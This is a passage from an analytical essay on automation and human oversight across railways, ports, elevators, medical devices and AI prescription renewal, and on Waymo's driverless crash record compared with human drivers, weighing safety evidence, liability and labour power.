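| 2024 | FRA issues a two-person rule with exceptions | Research and recent accident trends call for caution |
| 2026 | Another appeals court upholds the rule, 2–1 | A regulator can act before it has statistics on rare disasters |

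The court in 2021 also objected to the agency's procedure. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* quotes the court's complaint that the agency had proposed a two-person minimum, then imposed a one-person maximum by barring states from requiring a second person.

### What the regulator knew

The Federal Railroad Administration said in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) that it still lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. It pointed out that accidents caused by human error had risen from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, and that some trains were now almost three miles long. It also cited research on how engineers and conductors work together, and crews' accounts of narrowly avoided accidents. In one, a conductor ran out onto the nose of a locomotive to warn a small child who had not reacted to the horn.

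The rise in accidents is weak evidence for a second person, because the largest railroads were running their main-line trains with at least two people. One-person crews therefore did not cause most of the increase. Judge Branch, dissenting in 2026, similarly objected that the FRA had not connected these accidents to crew size or named one that a second person would have prevented.

But the lack of such an accident is also weak evidence that one person is enough. In the United States, one-person crews have worked mainly on small railroads. Suppose they cover 10 million train-miles a year. At the 2022 accident rate, they would have about 13 accidents a year. If working alone raised that rate by 20%, there would be fewer than three extra accidents a year, and the difference would take about seven years to stand out from chance. Disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic are far too rare to measure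 this way. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that the FRA did not have to wait for enough crashes to settle the question.

The unions' best safety argument is that some of a conductor's work is physical. If a train breaks down across a road, the conductor can separate the cars to let an ambulance through while the engineer stays at the controls. Positive train control, a system that brakes automatically to prevent collisions and speeding, cannot do that. The Federal Railroad Administration listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system doesn't. The system also covered only about 42% of the US network and sometimes failed.

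The railroads' best reply is that the conductor does not have to be on the train. If a road runs near the track, a conductor with a truck could cover several trains, and might reach the back of a three-mile train sooner than one who had to walk for an hour from the front. Railroads also point to Europe, where many freight trains have only a driver. The Federal Railroad Administration answered that European freight trains are much shorter, averaging about 40 cars, and that European rules require centralized control of signals and switches and a device that stops the train if the driver stops responding.

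Opponents of the rule also cite American examples. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews already operate safely. The railroads' favorite example is the Indiana Rail Road, a regional line. But it told the FRA that its one-person trains hauled a single commodity and no hazardous materials, so its record is weak evidence that one person could safely run a long train of mixed chemicals.

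### What a conductor costs

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost railroads $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for applying for exceptions and keeping them. It counted no wages for second crew members because the big railroads already employed them. The railroads said the rule's largest cost was the wages they could otherwise have saved. The majority in 2026 called this speculative. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority discounted the predicted labor costs partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews.

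The FRA's estimate does not settle whether the big railroads would have kept their conductors without the rule. If they would have, the rule costs them little but also prevents few accidents. If they would have removed conductors, the rule may save lives, but the lost savings count as a cost. Estimates of the rule's costs and benefits have to start from the same assumption about what the railroads would have done.

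Suppose the big railroads could do without 10,000 conductors, each costing $150,000 a year. They would save $1.5 billion a year before paying for trucks, equipment and replacement staff. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at about $13 million, so the conductors would have to prevent about 115 deaths a year, more than twice the death toll at Lac-Mégantic, to justify their cost through lives saved alone. Counting the property damage, injuries and pollution they prevent would lower that number, but probably not by enough to justify a conductor on every train. The case for keeping them is stronger on trains that carry oil or toxic chemicals.

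The rule partly accounts for this. Small railroads can keep established one-person operations and start new ones without hazardous cargo if they notify the FRA and meet safety conditions. Big railroads need approval for any one-person train. They have to submit a risk assessment, the public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA approves the plan if it is "as safe or safer than" a two-person crew.

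The rule allows exceptions for safer technology, as one would expect of a real safety rule. The Association of American Railroads, the big railroads' trade group, still called it "unfounded and unnecessary", according to Lassen (2024), in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*. In court, the association said the standard for an exception was virtually impossible to meet. The FRA's response to a well-supported application from a large railroad would be a good test of that claim.

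The rule keeps railroads from undercutting each other by removing conductors, but it does not apply to truckers. A study the association paid for projected that technology that lets trucks travel in closely spaced groups could cut trucking costs by about 29%. The FRA did not expect the rule to shift freight to the roads, because it estimated that the final version would cost less than the railroads had projected from the earlier proposal. If trucking does become much cheaper, though, railroads will push harder to remove the conductor, even if no rival railroad runs smaller crews.

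### Disaster, politics and the right to refuse

Lac-Mégantic put crew size on the agenda, but evidence about crew size did not decide what happened next. The FRA had the same gap in its data in 2016, 2019 and 2024, but the administration was different each time. Obama's administration proposed a crew-size rule, Trump's withdrew it and Biden's issued it. The second Trump administration then defended the rule in court, so train crews evidently had support in both parties by then. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a union, said the administration deserved "full credit".

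The rail unions had already won contracts that required conductors, and BNSF could not change its contract without its workers' consent. The unions also had enough influence in Washington to turn the practice into a rule. Their contracts and influence gave them more power than the threat of a strike, because Congress can impose a contract on railroads and their workers, as it did in December 2022 to prevent a national strike. So the restraint follows the workers' power to refuse more closely than it follows accident evidence, though the safety concern is reasonable.

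### Trains with nobody aboard

In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains about a mile and a half long with nobody aboard, on its own network of roughly 1,000 miles of track. Staff in Perth monitor them from hundreds of miles away. Australia's rail safety regulator approved the system in 2018, after Rio Tinto tested it with drivers in the cab. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, no US railroad has tried to adopt the Australian system.

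Rio Tinto had an unusually easy case for driverless trains. Few people live near the line. The company owns the mines, the trains and the track, so it pays for most of the damage if a train derails. In the inequality, its harm share λ is close to one, which gives it a strong reason to be careful even without a regulator. Driverless trains save wages, and they save time because they don't stop to change drivers. Rio Tinto said they would also eliminate about 1.5 million kilometers of road travel a year to take drivers to and from trains, which removes the danger of those trips.

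Both driverless trains and trains with a lone driver have had accidents. In 2024 a driverless Rio Tinto train ran into broken-down wagons and derailed, though nobody was hurt. In 2018 a lone driver for BHP, another mining company in the region, climbed down to inspect a train and it rolled away. It traveled 57 miles with nobody aboard before controllers deliberately derailed it.

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless metro line in 1981, Lille in France followed in 1983, and dozens of cities now have them. A metro is easier to automate than a freight railroad because its track is closed and has no road crossings, and many lines have platform doors that keep people off the rails. Serious accidents still happen. In Yokohama in 2019, an automatic train set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer, injuring 14 people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a manually driven train hit an automatic one, injuring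 more than 200 people.

Many driverless metros are new lines that had no drivers to replace. Paris converted an existing line, Line 1, to driverless operation, finishing in 2012. The operator installed platform doors and moved the drivers to other work instead of laying them off. When transport workers went on strike over pensions in late 2019, the city's two automatic lines kept running while most of the others closed or ran a limited service.

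By removing drivers, a metro operator therefore saves on wages and also makes the line much harder to shut down with a strike. The unions' best argument against removing them is that someone has to help passengers when a train stops in a tunnel. Operators can answer that staff who move around trains and stations can help without driving, and that platform doors prevent falls that a driver often cannot. Regulators allowed driverless trains where the track was well protected, which fits the safety explanation. But job protection seems to have mattered too, since Paris drivers accepted the change much more easily because they were promised other work.

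### A ban with an expiry date

About 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, over pay and automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction, until September 30, 2030. If employers follow agreed staffing terms, they can introduce partly automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a person for some moves. Those terms reportedly guarantee at least one union job for each added crane.

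The contract does not provide for lifting the ban if automated terminals turn out to be safer. It expires on a fixed date, when the union can bargain over the ban again. The train-crew rule, by contrast, has no end date but allows an exception for an operation that is equally safe.

In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union gave employers more freedom to mechanize in return for payments into a fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. In a 2008 contract it also accepted automated terminals, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have some. The work and its dangers are much the same on both coasts, so safety cannot easily explain why the West Coast union accepted full automation and the East Coast union refused it.

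The savings from automating a port are less certain than the fight over it suggests. In 2021, 28 years after Rotterdam opened an automated terminal, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that automation had cut terminals' operating costs by 15–35% but reduced productivity by 7–15%. Ports of Auckland abandoned its automation project in 2022 and wrote off about NZ$65 million.

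Suppose a terminal spends $100 million a year on operations and automation would save $25 million of that. If the equipment costs an extra $300 million and investors want an 8% return, they need $24 million a year. That leaves only $1 million a year to cover depreciation, so the cost gap S could easily be zero or negative. S should be larger at new terminals, which don't have to work around existing operations, and at terminals where wages are very high.

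There is less evidence on injuries. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2024 that the ten largest US container ports all used some automation. People in the industry told the office that automation could improve safety by separating workers from heavy machines, but they reported mixed effects on performance. Few good studies compare injury rates at automated and conventional terminals, and a terminal can look safer just because fewer people work there. A fair comparison would count injuries per container moved as well as per hour worked.

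The dockworkers' best safety argument is that an operator can stop when something unexpected happens, such as a container hanging loose or a mechanic walking into the wrong lane, while faulty or hacked software might not. Employers can reply that the surest way to protect people from a moving crane is to keep them out of the yard. The employers have the better argument inside a fenced-off yard, but their argument is less convincing beside the ship, where people still have to secure the containers.

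The union won the ban just after showing that it could close ports from Maine to Texas. Neither side settled the matter with accident figures. If automation saves employers little, they gave up less than one might infer from the strike.

### Fifty years of push buttons

Elevators are the longest-running case. Push-button elevators existed by the 1890s, but most went into houses and small apartment buildings because an early automatic car could handle only one call at a time. In a busy office tower, dozens of people might press buttons within a minute. People often say the technology was ready for fifty years while a nervous public held it back, but that account leaves out this technical limit.

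Early elevator operators used a lever to stop the car level with the floor, which took practice. They also opened the doors, kept people from getting caught in them, and worked with a dispatcher to spread the cars around the building. Manufacturers automated these jobs one by one. By the mid-1920s, the newest office elevators could stop level with the floor by themselves, and their operators mostly pressed buttons and closed doors.

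Elevator riders had reason to be nervous, because people had died falling into open shafts or when a car moved while they were stepping through the door. The most important protection was an interlock, which keeps the car from moving unless the doors are shut. It works with or without an operator, and may be more reliable than a tired operator. Some local codes still required an attendant, especially in busy buildings, and these rules changed more slowly than the technology.

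In September 1945, about 15,000 New York elevator operators, doormen and other building workers went on strike over pay and hours. The upper floors of office towers became almost unusable, and perhaps 1.5 million people could not get to work or had no work to do. The strike lasted less than a week, but it showed landlords how much the city depended on elevator operators.

The timing suggests that better technology did more than the New York strike to eliminate elevator operators. Popular accounts often credit the strike, and it surely made landlords more interested in automatic elevators. But Otis, the largest manufacturer, opened a fully automatic system in a large Dallas office building in 1950, far from the strike. The new controls could manage cars as a group, sending them where people were waiting and adjusting to the morning and evening rush. Manufacturers added emergency telephones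 and doors that reopened when they touched someone, and advertised how easy the elevators were to use.

Building owners then had a strong financial reason to remove operators. A building that ran six cars for 60 hours a week and paid operators $1.25 an hour would have spent $23,400 a year on their wages. New buildings opened without operators and old ones converted over the next two decades or so. The economist James Bessen later compared the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with modern ones and found that elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared largely because of automation.

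By then, the union's best argument was that an operator could keep a robber out of the car or calm the passengers if it got stuck. New York addressed the fear of crime partly with mirrors that let people see who was in a self-service elevator before they stepped in. Landlords could also reply that the interlocks and brakes, which prevented the deadliest accidents, worked without an operator.

For most of those fifty years, office buildings kept elevator operators because automatic elevators could not do the same job, not out of restraint. Once they could, operators lasted perhaps twenty more years, and much of that time was spent replacing old equipment. Accident evidence does not seem to have determined when the change happened. The operators' union could paralyze Manhattan with a strike in 1945, but that power did not save their jobs, because landlords could avoid the next strike by installing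 automatic elevators and no national regulator prevented them.

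## Medicine: does it matter who pays for the machine's mistakes?

A landlord who replaced elevator operators with push buttons saved their wages, but in medicine the savings and risks of a machine often go to different people. A doctor decides whether to use it, an insurer may be paying the person it would replace, and a patient gets hurt if it fails. Payment rules and malpractice law can therefore keep a specialist in the room or remove one even when the machine's safety hasn't changed.

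### Sedation without an anesthetist

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, sedated patients for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies (in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat). It gave propofol, a fast-acting drug that can stop breathing. The drug's US label restricts its use to people trained in general anesthesia, so a clinic normally needs an anesthetist (a specialist doctor or nurse) to give it. With Sedasys, the doctor doing the procedure and an ordinary nurse could sedate the patient without an anesthetist.

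The nurse set a dose rate, and the machine delivered a first dose over three minutes while tracking the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It periodically prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and limited any increase in the dose if the patient was slow to respond. If the patient's oxygen fell too far or breathing stopped, the machine cut off the drug. It could lower the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it.

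The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied mainly on a 2007 trial of 1,000 patients, described in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). About half the patients got Sedasys, and the rest got an older combination of drugs from a nurse. The main measure combined how far and how long a patient's oxygen level fell below 90%, so 20 seconds at 85% would count as 100. In colonoscopies, the Sedasys patients averaged 18 and the others 99. In upper endoscopies, the averages were 39 and 60, a difference that could easily be chance. Sedasys patients also recovered faster, and none of them died or went to the hospital.

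But 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others (1.0%). With only 17 cases in all, this difference could also be due to chance. The FDA still had good reason to worry, because deeply sedated patients may stop breathing and the teams using the machine had no training in general anesthesia.

The FDA's advisers voted 8–2 in 2009 to approve Sedasys with conditions, but the agency rejected it in 2010. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that the FDA wanted data from a trial with anesthesiologists in the control group, and that the company said nobody had raised this before. The company's choice to leave them out had been reasonable in 2007, when most colonoscopy patients had no anesthetist. *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) reports that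 the share of patients with an anesthetist rose from about 14% in 2003 to more than 30% in 2009 and nearly 50% in 2013. By the time Sedasys reached the market, the trial's control group no longer matched the usual care for about half of patients.

Johnson & Johnson appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the FDA agreed to reconsider the application. In May 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys for light to moderate sedation of reasonably healthy adults, and only for those two procedures. One trained team member had to do nothing but manage the sedation, and an anesthesia professional had to be on site for emergencies.

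The FDA also set out how that last condition could be lifted. The company had to run two studies of Sedasys in ordinary use. In one, with 866 patients, a single missed alarm could keep the condition in place. In the other, with 7,430 patients, two rescues by an anesthesia professional would keep it in place, as would a single rescue that resulted from poor training. Passing the larger study would show with 99% confidence that such rescues were rarer than one in 1,000. Since the FDA included a test for dropping the condition, it is unlikely to have imposed it only to protect anesthetists' jobs.

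### Savings for the insurer, costs for the clinic

Sedasys looked cheap. The New Pittsburgh Courier (2015) put its cost at $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with about $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. Tobe, the publisher of *The Robot Report*, put the anesthesiologist's cost at $600 to $2,000.

However, the clinic that paid for the machine often could not collect the savings. CMS's *Policy and payment changes to the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule for 2015* (2014), from the agency that runs Medicare, explains the payment rule for screening colonoscopies. If the doctor doing the colonoscopy also provided the sedation, one fee covered both. A separate anesthetist got a separate payment. Using the low figure for the anesthetist, and leaving out staff and drugs, the costs of sedation would divide like this:

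| Per colonoscopy | Separate anesthetist | Sedasys |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's extra payment | $600 | $0 |
| Clinic's cost for the machine | $0 | $150 |
| Total | $600 | $150 |

Switching to Sedasys saves $450 overall, but the insurer gains $600 and the clinic loses $150. Because the clinic makes the choice, the cost gap S in the inequality is negative even though the machine is much cheaper. A clinic that employs its own anesthetists and keeps part of their fees loses even more. Patients also had little reason to push for the machine, since Medicare stopped charging them a share of the anesthetist's bill for a screening colonoscopy in 2015.

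The rule requiring an anesthesia professional on site raised costs further. Hospitals have anesthetists in the building anyway, but a small endoscopy center might have to pay one to stand by. At $1,600 a day, spread over 16 procedures, that would add $100 to each. Clinics that still used the older drugs had no anesthetist's fee to save, so for them Sedasys was an extra expense, partly offset by faster recovery.

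### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson gave up on Sedasys in March 2016. Only a handful of US hospitals had bought it, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*. The company told Ready that safety concerns had not led to the decision. At least one customer, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, wanted to keep using the machine.

Anesthesiologists had fought Sedasys for years. Their professional society supported the FDA's rejection, and Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* describes the committee the society set up after the approval. They had a lot of money at stake. If half of the 14 million colonoscopies a year involved an anesthetist at $600 each, the fees came to $4.2 billion a year. But some patients had in fact been deeply sedated, and the society later issued guidelines for using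 the machine. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who ran anesthesia services at the University of Chicago Medicine, was preparing to try it when the company withdrew it.

Keeping the anesthetist also may not have been safer. Ready describes a study of more than three million colonoscopies in which patients with an anesthetist had a 13% higher risk of complications. Apfelbaum was not surprised, because doctors can work faster and more aggressively on a deeply sedated patient. But the study did not randomly assign patients, and its results don't show how Sedasys would have compared.

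Doctors had practical complaints too. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the machine's inability to increase the dose by itself, its restriction to moderate sedation, and a dosing schedule too slow for quick procedures. The first dose took three minutes, a long wait before a procedure that averaged just under seven minutes in the company's early tests. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned that patients often need deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs.

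The narrow approval and the payment rules probably explain the weak sales best. Safety concerns and the anesthesiologists' lobbying had most of their effect earlier, by delaying and narrowing the approval. If clinics had been able to keep the savings, they would have had strong reason to press for the follow-up studies and a wider approval. But most of the clinics that turned Sedasys down would not have saved money by using it, so it fails the cost condition for restraint.

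### Liability before and after approval

Johnson & Johnson would probably not have had to pay for most harm caused by Sedasys. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval, which Sedasys later received, blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Patients could still sue the doctor or clinic for using Sedasys carelessly.

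American courts generally judge doctors by what competent colleagues do. A doctor who used Sedasys where others would call an anesthetist therefore took a legal risk, even if the machine was just as safe. Approval reduced the maker's harm share λ, but medical custom raised the doctor's. Custom can also favor a machine, because once most doctors use it, a doctor who refuses has to explain why.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

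In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that checks for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the image. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in a year. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

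Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 819 patients in primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 91% of those without. The correct diagnoses came from an expert reading center with better equipment. The software missed 13% of cases, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam, so for them the alternative is no exam. The added harm ΔH may well be negative, as it is for an autoland system when the pilot has collapsed. Eye doctors also had less to lose than anesthesiologists did, because the software sends them new patients.

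The company accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that makers of autonomous AI should do this. This protects the doctor who buys the system and gives the company a direct reason to care about accuracy. If one exam in 20,000 led to a $200,000 payout, liability would cost $10 per exam. If the error rate doubled, the cost would rise to $20, a large part of what a clinic can charge for the exam.

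A company will offer to pay for its machine's mistakes only if it expects to be able to afford them. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so another exam a year later may catch what the first one missed, but propofol can kill a patient within minutes. Accepting liability for Sedasys would therefore have been much more expensive, and a company's willingness to accept liability is partly a sign that the task is fairly safe to automate.

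The exam received its own billing code in 2021, and Medicare set a national rate of about $45 the next year, so clinics get paid for using the software, which they didn't for Sedasys. Uptake was still slow. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims for exams of this kind from 2018 to mid-2023 in a large database of US insurance claims. If clinics now did 100,000 exams a year, they would reach only about one in 300 of the roughly 30 million Americans diagnosed with diabetes. A clinic has to buy a camera and train someone to use it, and if it clears $15 per exam, it needs 1,000 exams to recover $15,000 of those costs. Many small practices don't have that many patients with diabetes.

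### One radiologist instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested whether AI could take over part of this work. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

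Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some cancers would never have made the woman ill, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because they include the dangerous ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that screening with AI is no worse, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

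For every 100 women, two-person reading takes 200 readings, and the AI arrangement took about 112. If the software cleared the low-risk images alone, only about 20 readings would remain. That next step would save roughly as much work as the first, so small savings don't explain why a radiologist still reads those images.

A better reason is that the trial tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. Somebody also has to decide which women to call back, using earlier images and the software's markings. Testing the software alone would take another very large trial, and about two years after that to see which cancers it had missed. Hospitals would also have to persuade women to accept a result that no person had checked.

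Blame seems a less likely explanation in Sweden than in the United States. Swedish patients can get compensation for avoidable injuries through public insurance without proving that anybody was careless, so a hospital gains less from having a radiologist to blame. Job protection is also a weak explanation for keeping the last radiologist, because Sweden is short of radiologists.

### Insulin pumps and announced meals

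People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood sugar, and too much can kill them within hours. In 2016 the FDA approved the first pump that adjusted the background dose automatically, using readings from a sensor. Users still had to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal before eating.

The reason was mostly technical. Food can raise blood sugar within about 15 minutes, but injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a pump that waits for the rise acts too late. If it tries to catch up with a big dose, the insulin keeps working after the meal is over, and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Announcing the meal lets the pump start earlier, so the person was making the machine work better. This fits Mindell's view of automation and is not a case of restraint.

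Makers have gradually reduced the work for users. With a pump that the FDA cleared in 2023, users enter only whether a meal is smaller than usual, typical or larger, and researchers have tested systems that don't require users to announce meals.

Liability may add to the makers' caution. If a user forgets to announce a meal, blood sugar rises and the harm usually builds slowly. If a pump mistakes a sensor error for a meal and gives a large dose of insulin, the user could collapse that evening, and the pump's records would show why. The maker is much more likely to pay for the second mistake than for the first, so it has a reason to make the user responsible for announcing meals even if the two errors do equal harm overall.

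Rather than wait for the companies, some people with diabetes began sharing free software in about 2015 for building automatic systems from existing pumps and sensors. Some run their systems without announcing meals. These users bear nearly all the harm from their systems, so their λ is close to one, and they get nearly all the benefit. Some of them chose more autonomy than companies would sell, which suggests that the companies' caution was not only about safety. But the builders were unusually skilled and motivated, so their choice doesn't show that the same system would be safe for everybody.

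### Software that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled it did not plan to intervene. The system can renew about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It cannot renew controlled drugs, and Doctronic left out injections.

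Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to IT Brief UK, and the software can then act alone in that class. The company would still check a 10% sample. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and the sample would catch only about one of them. Sampling can show that a system is getting worse, but it doesn't protect most of the patients the system harms.

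In August the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor authorizing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved in 97% of cases. This figure favors the AI, because a second doctor could overturn an objection but didn't review approvals. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

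All these doctors worked for Doctronic, though Utah has begun an independent review. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported Doctronic's own figure of 99.2% agreement between its system and clinicians, which may measure something different. A second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before it allows lighter checks, and Doctronic's 91% would have met neither threshold.

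In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a statement signed by 11 of its 14 members, which said the board had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterward. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. By October the program had four companies, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. A gatekeeper can evidently lose its veto when another part of the same government can waive the rules.

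Utah made approval easier to get without reducing Doctronic's liability, at least on paper. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for running the system and preserves all of patients' rights to sue. The company must also cover any claims against the state offices that granted the waiver, and either side can end the agreement at any time. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "We will take the risk."

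Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the board, argues that clinicians remain liable while companies selling medical AI try to avoid the same accountability. Doctronic's contract partly addresses this concern, but JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the law on malpractice by AI is still unsettled. Patients who sue will have to show what a careful AI should have done, and no court has much experience with that question.

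A company's promise to pay is also limited by its assets and insurance. A start-up with $20 million in assets and a $5 million policy could pay at most a quarter of a $100 million loss, so its real harm share for that loss is 0.25. A software fault can affect more patients than one doctor's mistakes, because it can reach everyone who renews the same drug before anybody notices. Utah could require more insurance as the number of renewals grows, which would also give the insurer a reason to ask how many of those renewals a doctor still checks.

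## Cars and trucks: is the system with a human in it safer?

American streets now have both driverless taxis and cars with driver assistance, which still need a responsible driver. Carmakers offered driver assistance on more than half of the new models for sale in 2023. Both are in everyday use and have crash records, so researchers can test more directly on roads than in cockpits or clinics whether keeping a human makes a system safer.

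### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with the rates of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same cities. Most of its authors work for Waymo, but the paper was peer-reviewed. Waymo's rate of injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval, 87% to 99%). Its rate of crashes with serious injuries was 85% lower, but there were so few of these crashes that the interval ran from 39% to 99%.

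Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over that distance on the same kinds of streets. Its cars had about 180, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
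| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |

The advantage is smallest for rear-end crashes, which a car can do little to prevent when somebody else runs into it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, whereas people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate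 was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). In 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes that involved only two vehicles, the Waymo car was in front.

### How far to trust the comparison

The size of the benefit depends heavily on which human benchmark is used. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis spend most of their time, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer than Teoh and colleagues' benchmark.

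Adjusting the benchmark is reasonable because Waymo's taxis often drive late at night in crowded places. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that people who drove at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with those people, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (interval 77% to 88%).

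However, the streets are slow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped. Results also varied by city. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about the same as human drivers', though it had driven few miles there. So there is strong evidence that driverless taxis are safer in central Phoenix, but only weak evidence that a driverless family car would be safer on a rural highway.

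Another concern is that Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the descriptions that all driverless-car companies file. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model inferred this from the text in only seven. Many filings named a police agency in a separate field, but in 46% of those, the description omitted the police and made the crash seem too minor to report.

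Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, so they may have counted too few crashes. But even if the true number were twice as high, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

Empty cars also lower the driverless injury figures. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody aboard. Among crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 66% of the human-driven ones and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Avoiding injuries this way is still a benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cause other crashes.

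Deaths are too rare to compare precisely, since 271 million miles would include about six fatal crashes at the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. A software fault can also repeat across a whole fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. A low average crash rate would not reveal this fault.

### What driver assistance adds

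Insurance claims allow a fairly direct comparison between driverless cars and cars with driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than newer cars with modern driver-assistance features. If the average car has 100 claims, the newer cars have about 80 and Waymo has 8, so the newer cars are much closer to the average car than to a driverless one.

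Even that improvement may not come from the steering. New cars also have automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is imminent, and their owners may drive more carefully. IIHS (2024) tried to separate these effects using Nissan Rogues and BMWs. Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with neither. Rogues that also had Nissan's driver assistance had 62% fewer.

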